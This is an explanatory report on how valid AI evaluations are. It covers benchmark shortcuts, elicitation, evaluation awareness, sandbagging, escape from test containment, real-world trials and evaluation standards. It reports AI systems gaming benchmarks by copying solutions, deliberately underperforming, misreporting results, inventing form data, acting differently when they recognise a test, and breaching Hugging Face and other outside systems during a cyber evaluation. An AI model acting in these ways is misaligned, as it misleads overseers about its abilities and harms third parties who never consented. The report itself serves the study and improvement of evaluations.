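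Opus 4.6 was already solving most of BrowseComp, so reruns may recover fewer successes on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Reruns also help only when someone has noticed the shortcut. In the single-agent version, Anthropic's improved detector found three unintended solutions that the original had missed.

### Why Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro

Some models copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks, which they could do because the test environments contained each software project's full history, including the correct solution. The ranking company Artificial Analysis therefore replaced the benchmark in its Coding Agent Index with DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, in mid-June 2026, The Decoder reports.

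Datacurve had flagged the same problem in more than 12% of the Claude Opus runs it reviewed on SWE-bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in pointing out faults in a competing benchmark, but Artificial Analysis gave the same reason for dropping SWE-bench Pro.

The change raised OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76 on the index, moving it past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro. Copying by other agents can't by itself explain that low score. The new benchmark also has different tasks, and the broken tasks that OpenAI later found in the old one may have hurt some agents more than others. To isolate the effect of copying, someone would have to rerun the old tasks without the project history.

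The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has built an environment that makes this possible. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center hid the history and blocked the site that hosts the projects' code. The center warns that these fixes may be incomplete.

Artificial Analysis now looks for such shortcuts, which it calls *reward hacking*, in two of the index's three benchmarks. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes the check for Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work in a computer terminal. A language model reads every passing attempt, and the attempt scores zero if the agent obtained the answer instead of working it out. Agents may read documentation, and an agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task keeps its score.

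The check can miss an answer that the model memorized in training and presents with plausible working. The language model doing the reading also needs checking against human verdicts, like any other grader. Artificial Analysis applies different rules to the other benchmark and advises interpreting reward hacking rates only within each benchmark.

### When the testers get less than the model can do

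Weak elicitation makes a score too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a suite like the developer's. In guidance from July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which testers adjust the prompts, reasoning effort and other settings, and record what they changed and how the results changed. The grading should be the same for every model, but the prompts need not be, because testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that doesn't suit it.

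Tuning can also make a score too high. Suppose the testers try ten equally good prompts on the erratic model from the previous section, whose average score varies by 3 points between runs. The best of the ten runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so a model with a true rate of 15% will seem to have a rate of almost 20%.

The Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

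- 2 to 5 tasks for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which the testers do not look at during tuning.

It calls tuning on the same data as the final test one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The split would make the developer's final score less precise. If the developer kept a quarter of its 120 tasks for that score, the standard error would double from 3.3 points to 6.5. But the Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A developer that had written 160 tasks could tune on the 40 it planned to publish and keep the other 120 for the final test.

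It is harder to say how much a score would rise with more effort. The Network refers testers to an AISI post on cyber tasks, where larger budgets led to higher success rates. VentureBeat reports that on DeepSWE, agents that ran longer or cost more did not consistently solve more tasks. The two findings are compatible, because the DeepSWE result compares different agents, and an inefficient agent can run for a long time or cost a lot and still fail.

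Testers can learn more by giving one model several budgets. Suppose the developer's model solves 12 tasks with a small budget, 18 with four times as much and 24 with sixteen times as much. Its score of 15% then reflects the middle budget, and the developer should ask how large a budget an attacker could have. If the model had still solved only 18 tasks with the largest budget, the result would be more reassuring, though someone might later get more out of the same model with a better scaffold.

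Refusals can also hide ability. Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero if it ends in a refusal, and reports the share of such attempts as the most that refusals could have lowered the model's score. If 6 of the 102 failures in the developer's first test were refusals, the model might otherwise have solved 24 tasks and reached the cutoff. Some coding agents respond to a refusal by switching to another model, often a weaker one, so the score partly reflects that model's ability.

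When checking a model for dangerous abilities, testers can ask for a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, presumably for such tests.

### How often models recognise a test

Models can recognise a test from inconsistent tool responses, invented data or an obstacle that looks deliberate, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. This is called *evaluation awareness*. Environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

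Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness from models' internal activity. Investigators use tools for reading that activity to review each test conversation, and a language model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

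Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

These rates don't show how much the test results are off, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test in 43% of conversations might behave better in those conversations, worse, or a mix of both. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2.

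### What recognition does to behaviour

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real uses of Codex, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the common worry that models behave well only when they know someone is testing them.

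The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. They mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of test runs, but in only 5–24% of real uses. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they wrongly inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

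The models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, though the real cases only roughly matched the test cases and six models is a small sample. OpenAI concludes that the test was useful for comparing models, even though it would have overestimated how often each one ignores warnings.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. As expected, adding one sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate, from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the task was otherwise the same, the added sentence very likely caused the drop. But the experiment used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

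Researchers can also suppress internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. In a similar experiment summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little.

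Changing what a model writes about being tested seems to matter less. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found limited effect on the models' behaviour. A written remark about a test may therefore be a poor guide to whether recognising the test affected the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

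### Could a model hide an ability?

These results all concern behaviour such as respecting warnings or taking shortcuts. The hypothetical developer needs to know whether its model would deliberately fail cyber tasks, which is called *sandbagging*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible. People could instruct a model to underperform, or the model could do so on its own, for example to improve its chances of deployment. But the experiments on warnings, shortcuts and internal signals give no estimate of how much sandbagging would lower a score on dangerous tasks.

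Evaluation awareness can affect capability tests too. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that one model's reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training, in tests of capability as well as alignment. The developer could look for patterns of failure that suggest sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Its successor model failed three tasks that the older model had solved, which could easily be chance. If it had failed many such tasks, all of them dangerous, while improving at ordinary programming, sandbagging would be a serious possibility. A model that hid its ability more consistently would pass this check.

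Models would be less likely to recognise tests that were more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers had models continue real conversations, and the models judged these to be tests about as often as they judged live use to be a test. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because someone has to simulate the responses of their tools, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal that it is a test.

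Fewer visible problems may not mean that a model is safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR says that later models that appear to misbehave less may only have learned to avoid detection, and that testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. In a small example from peralice, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice first suspected the grader of raising false alarms, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

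### When an agent can leave the test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Kumari, the models were focused on solving the evaluation and were trying to reach information about it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

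A test does not measure the intended task if the environment differs from the specification. Suppose the developer designs a task for a closed network, but a configuration error lets the agent reach the internet. The agent may succeed by using outside information, or it may fail only because it spent its time on the wrong target. The testers should set the result aside, fix the environment and run the task again.

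The damage to outsiders matters more than the lost result, because they never agreed to take part. Safe containment should therefore be a separate criterion for judging the suite. Someone who did not build the environment should check that an agent can reach only what the specification allows, and repeat the check for each more capable model. Because even a careful check covers only the routes that somebody thought to test, a person should also monitor outside connections during the test and have the authority to stop the run.

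Agents often need internet access to install software or read documentation, so evaluators have good reason not to cut it off entirely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential and isolating test environments carefully.

OpenAI has since signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal systems. ITPro attributes the agreements to political pressure. OpenAI says they build on years of work with outside evaluators, including an investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

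Containment matters most for the developer's 30 tasks on moving between machines, because a model that is good at them has some of the skills it would need to leave the test network. A better scaffold or a larger budget would make those skills more effective, so the developer should check containment again before using either.

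## Do test results hold in real use?

Suppose the hypothetical developer has contained its model, closed the shortcuts and drawn out the model's best performance. It knows how well the model does on 120 tasks in a test environment, but its decision depends on what attackers could do with the model elsewhere. The score can inform that decision only if it holds outside the test environment (external validity). Using it to forecast outcomes such as successful attacks requires predictive validity.

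More testing of the same kind can't establish either. Even if the developer ran a second cyber suite and its scores agreed with the first suite's, both might use networks that nobody defends. To learn whether scores carry over to real use, someone has to compare them with an outcome that doesn't come from the test or its grader.

Few people have checked whether test results hold in real use. Costa collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress up to August 2026, of which 62 were benchmark results and only four were field experiments. Costa chose them to study how computing power relates to capability. That purpose favours benchmarks, so the true imbalance may be smaller.

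### Ways to measure a real outcome

| Design | What it can show | Cost and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review the system's work | Whether the work is good enough to use | Weeks of experts' time | Experts disagree with each other |
| Randomised trial | How much access to AI changes what people achieve | Months, with many paid participants | Models go out of date before the results appear |
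| Field data | What happens in ordinary use | Often cheap, but available only after release | Other causes can produce the same pattern |
| A long task in a real setting | Whether the system can do the task at all | Days or weeks, and sometimes tens of thousands of dollars | Too few attempts to estimate a success rate |

Field data can show a developer how far to trust its evaluation suite next time, but they can also mislead. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that field studies of programmers often count lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both counts without raising productivity, because programmers can produce longer code that does no more, or split one job into several tasks.

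### Would maintainers accept the code?

In a real software project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it, whereas SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of its problems. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

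On average, the share of problems on which a model passed the tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share for which maintainers would have merged its change. But the maintainers were strict with people too. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes METR gave them, all of which the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. This reduced the average gap to about 24 points.

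The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Depending on the true figure, the gap could be from about 15 to 30 points, so the maintainers' inconsistency is very unlikely to explain all of it.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many problems (61) as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), so anyone choosing between the three on test scores would have missed that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

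How much the gap matters depends on the decision. A manager who wants to use a model's code without supervision should care about every kind of rejection. The hypothetical developer can ignore complaints about style, because an attacker doesn't need tidy code. If it had security experts review its model's 18 successes, they should judge whether each attack would work against a real target.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. In a check of 27 problems, the tests had rejected a valid change on only one, but that sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's hardest problems found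 many tests that reject correct solutions.

### Did AI make developers faster?

A model's score when it works alone doesn't show how much it helps a person. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR measured this effect with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined each task before its coin flip, splitting up the work afterwards couldn't make AI look better.

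The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Users' impressions and experts' forecasts were therefore poor substitutes for measuring the time. Measuring it was expensive, since the developers' pay alone came to roughly $74,000, at $150 an hour for about 490 hours.

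That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up that covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

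If developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up, the measured time saving will be too low. Suppose AI halves the time for one task in five and makes no difference to the others. If all tasks normally take equally long, the average saving is 10%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only one in nine of the remaining tasks benefits, and the measured saving falls to 5.6%.

A pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data is consistent with this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold from the experiment.

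### Novices in a biology laboratory

For dangerous abilities, the important question is often whether a model helps someone do what they couldn't do before, which researchers call *uplift*. Written tests suggest that models give novices substantial uplift in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult written and programming tasks, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These novices also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

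The figure of 4.16 is hard to interpret as a simple ratio of scores, because the largest gain Zhang and colleagues describe on a single test was about fourfold. The effect was still clearly large.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

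Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completing the three core tasks as the main outcome. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

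Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, though chance could plausibly explain the difference. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with models were more likely to complete the step in 21 of them. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

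Both studies included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain much of the contrast. The written tests probably overstated how much these models would help a novice in a laboratory. But accuracy on questions and success at physical tasks are different quantities, so the two studies can't show how much to lower written scores in general.

### Reading the mismatch

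The written tests may not be valid for this purpose. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they learned some skills better by watching than by reading. A designer who accepts this explanation should add tests of novices doing practical work.

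Users may also have failed to get the best help the models could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to models. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for help. However, those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not help. A trial could compare untrained users with people who had learned to question a model well.

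The laboratory trial was also too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group.

Before the results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. Both predicted rates were far too high. But the interval for the observed ratio includes 2.25, so the trial can't rule out that models raise the completion rate by the predicted factor.

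Finally, models have changed since the trial, which ended in August 2025 and which Hong and colleagues published six months later. Anthropic's leading model was Claude Opus 4 when the trial started, and the company had released Opus 5 by July 2026. Higher written scores for newer models wouldn't show that they are more useful in a laboratory, since the trial called such scores into question. Repeating the full trial for every model is impractical because the participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Researchers could instead repeat only the cell culture task, where enough people succeed to reveal a change.

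These explanations can all be partly right. It would be a mistake to settle on one without checking, for example by dismissing the written tests because of a trial that could easily have missed a real effect.

### What a randomised trial can establish

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives five principles for judging such trials: whether the outcome represents the ability in question, whether access to AI caused the difference, where else the result applies, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether others can check the work. As with the qualities of a suite, strength on one principle doesn't make up for weakness on another.

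The paper also provides a template for stating a result. For the laboratory trial, it would read roughly, "Among novices attempting these core tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone." This claim is much narrower than "AI doesn't help novices make viruses". A claim about trained biologists, later models or a complete project would need more evidence.

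The main strength of random assignment is that it can show cause. If employees who use AI get more done, they may simply be the most motivated employees. Random assignment rules out that explanation as long as people comply with it. In METR's follow-up, developers held back some tasks before assignment, which made the sample unrepresentative but kept the comparison fair for the tasks they submitted. Developers also abandoned some tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, which made the comparison itself less trustworthy. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

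The guidelines also set a p-value below 0.005 as the standard for new claims about AI's effects. Among people who attended nearly all of the laboratory sessions, 79.7% of those with AI models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others. The p-value for this difference was 0.025, which meets the conventional standard of 0.05 but not the guidelines' standard. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research, and the paper calls for expert review and pilot tests before anyone relies on them.

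### Long tasks in the real world

Test scores can also be too low. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can't practically help it past each one or give each task a large budget. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks, usually in real settings. In these tasks, people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and researchers study the full record of its actions instead of relying on a score.

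In their first such evaluation, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because it had lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had reached a decision.

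The record of the run also showed problems that a pass mark alone would not have shown. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, so even a real-world outcome can be a weak measure of quality.

A success like this is good evidence that an agent can do a task, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. By the same calculation as for METR's five longest tasks, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Such runs can't rank models, because differences between attempts may be larger than differences between models. They are also hard to repeat, since websites and review systems change.

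Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would demonstrate, recording when and why people intervened, and publishing the costs and the full record. They also suggest practice runs and live monitoring. Without a list of interventions, readers can't tell how much of the work the agent did.

The hypothetical developer could have its model attack a replica of a power company's network, with a security expert on hand to fix technical faults. If the model succeeded, the developer would have a strong reason to add safeguards, but it could conclude very little from a single failure. The developer also couldn't learn from the replica how the company's staff would respond to a real attack, and it can't attack the company to find out.

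### When nobody can collect the outcome

For the worst harms, there may never be enough outcomes to compare with test scores. Evaluators can't cause these harms on purpose, and they would learn little by waiting for them. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one.

The link between score and harm then depends on a *risk model*, which breaks the path to the harm into steps and estimates each one. Suppose the developer uses these invented figures for an insider at the power company:

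| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The insider starts the attack without getting caught | 50% | 50% |
| The attack spreads through the network | 10% | 20% |
| The attack causes lasting damage | 40% | 40% |
| All three | 2% | 4% |

If each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying them gives the chance of the whole attack. The developer's suite provides evidence only about the network step. Suppose each estimate with the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 32%. Independent errors would partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3), giving a range from about 1.2% to 13%.

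Researchers can check some steps with safer substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did. But their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since the worst case might involve better tools or more skilled users.

Expert judgement has to fill the gaps, and its record in these trials is poor. Forecasters overestimated how many novices would complete the core laboratory tasks, and experts predicted that AI would save developers time, but it slowed them down. Lowering experts' risk estimates to correct for such errors could be a mistake, because experts can also underestimate what novices can do without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, but more than half of those without models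 succeeded at it. A risk model that treated a lack of hands-on skill as a strong barrier at that step would have underestimated the risk.

The developer can test its experts by asking them to predict the results of safe trials beforehand. It should also write down the evidence and range for every step, so outsiders can see which estimates the conclusion depends on. If it would add safeguards at 13% but not at 1.2%, more network tasks may not settle the decision, because much of the uncertainty is about how often insiders get caught and how much damage they could do.

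## Which standards and checklists exist, and do they pick out good suites?

Even if the developer wrote down its evidence for every step, outsiders would still have to judge it. Researchers and governments have published checklists, guidance and reporting formats that could help them. But a suite might do well on a checklist and still be poor, so the checklists also need to be tested for whether they pick out good suites.

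### Scoring benchmarks with BetterBench

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) score benchmarks against 46 criteria. They developed the criteria by interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers and by looking at benchmarking in fields from transistor hardware to bioinformatics. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. An average of 10 or more counts as reasonably good.

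The researchers scored 24 benchmarks. Sixteen were for *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, and eight were for other kinds of AI. The average scores at each stage of a benchmark's life were:

| Stage | Example of a criterion | Foundation models | Other AI | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Did experts in the subject take part? | 10.6 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
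| Implementation | Is the evaluation code available? | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Do the developers specify a licence? | 10.3 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Can users report problems? | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks provided no easy way to replicate their first published results, and four more provided scripts for only some of those results. For 14 benchmarks, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty.

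MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, scored lowest overall (5.5), while GPQA scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

Reuel and colleagues included only criteria that they and the interviewees agreed on and that a benchmark's developer controls. They left out qualities that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily verify, such as whether a model can get a better score without getting better at the task. This makes the scoring more objective, but some of the omitted qualities matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the results.

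### Official guidance

Governments have so far published advice instead of scores. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (NIST, 2026), NIST's best practices for automated benchmark evaluations were a draft open for public comment in February 2026. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, comes from a NIST centre whose job includes helping industry develop voluntary standards.

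The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft when it published its own guidance in July 2026. The Network represents nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance describes how third-party evaluators who use existing tests can define the purpose of an evaluation, choose a benchmark, run it and look for faults.

Some of the advice deals with problems that a total score can hide. The Network warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score. It therefore recommends choosing automation deliberately and comparing the automatic grades with human ones. It also suggests trying a few items first and comparing the results with published scores, in case a hosting service is providing a degraded version of the model.

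The guidance does not cover how to build an evaluation, test an agent or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people. It therefore omits most of what the hypothetical developer needs, because the developer built its own 120 tasks, an agent attempts them, and the hardest question is what a score of 15% means. However, the Network says many of its practices also apply to agent tests, and AISI reports that its next best practices will focus particularly on agents.

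The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate *internal validity*, external validity and reproducibility, the Network notes. In research generally, a result has internal validity if it comes from what the researchers meant to study and not from a fault in the study. If the developer's 30 tasks on avoiding detection were broken, the score of zero on them would lack internal validity.

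The code is voluntary, so its appendix binds only the companies that sign it, but the AI Act applies to the others too. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers practices drawn from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology that may promote the same three qualities.

### What people agree on

In a *Delphi study*, participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, so they can change their minds. In a 2026 Delphi study, 121 people from four groups considered 32 practices for AI evaluation and agreed on 27.

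This was very probably the study behind the guidance from Evals-Consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes its method as effectively a preregistered Delphi protocol, meaning the organisers set out the procedure in advance. They sought people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the finished guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

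Whether a practice counts as "agreed" in such a study depends on the rule for consensus. Suppose 90% of the people in each of three groups of 30 support a practice, but only 15 of the 31 people in a fourth group do. Overall support is 79%, so the practice would pass a rule that requires 75% of all participants but fail one that requires 75% of each group. If the fourth group is the developers who would have to do the work, the second rule is a better guide to whether anyone will follow the practice.

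The Network's meeting with industry in December 2025 gives an idea of where such disagreements come from. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, such as having a clear objective and reporting uncertainty. It also lists five open questions, and people's costs and incentives probably explain much of the difficulty with three of them:

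- **What to share.** Outside researchers gain from openness, while the developer bears the cost if the items leak or if someone finds an embarrassing mistake.
- **How flexible report templates should be.** A policymaker who compares many reports benefits from a fixed format. An evaluator with an unusual test has to force it into that format or leave parts blank.
- **What to prioritise.** A large company can afford repeated runs and expert reviewers, but a small evaluator may have to choose between them.

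Members of the Network have since published answers to some of these questions. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets about cyberattacks. That exception could cover nearly all the tasks in the hypothetical developer's suite.

Even unanimous agreement among experts wouldn't show that a practice works. Experts agreed that early-2025 AI tools would save experienced programmers time, but METR's trial found that the tools slowed them down.

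### What a reporting format lets a reader check

A *reporting format* is a standard list of things that evaluators should disclose about a test. Different formats help readers to answer different questions.

To help readers compare scores, *Evaluation Cards* combines published information about models, benchmarks and results into one record. Software then flags missing settings needed to rerun the test, gaps in the documentation, and scores that differ between reports. It also shows whether a score comes from the model's developer or an outsider.

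*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report and justify six kinds of context: who they are, the evaluation's scope, its methods, their access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. Most of the reports it examined left out important details, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access evaluators had. Readers of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed this kind of information because OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

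PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning an evaluation, registering the plan in advance and reporting what happened. Readers should be able to see whether the evaluators changed the plan after seeing the results, including any goals they revised because of the analysis. With a registered plan, outsiders could check whether the hypothetical developer chose to average its four group scores only after seeing that the average was below the cutoff.

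*Evaluation Cards* also shows that little of this information is available. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

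Some of this gap may come from how the data were collected. Testing software can export its settings along with the scores, but a score copied from a leaderboard or announcement may be missing settings that the developer published elsewhere.

The figure for documentation needs similar caution. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information that *Evaluation Cards* checks for. But much of that information comes from a separate set of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. The median benchmark therefore probably has no description there, and its low figure may reflect gaps in that set more than what the benchmark's designers wrote.

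Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This threshold doesn't account for chance. Two identical runs of the erratic model that averages 15% on the developer's 120 tasks would differ by more than 5 percentage points about one time in five. A gap above the threshold is a good reason to check the settings, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

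### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Author | Purpose | Criteria | Who applies it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | Reuel and colleagues | Scoring public benchmarks | 46, with up to 15 points each | Its authors, who invite corrections | Construct validity and private tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | NIST | Guiding automated benchmark tests | Recommended practices, no score | Evaluators, voluntarily | Some advice specific to third parties, which the Network added |
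| Guidance of July 2026 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Choosing and running existing tests | Recommended practices, no score | Third-party evaluators, voluntarily | Building tests, testing agents, interpreting results |
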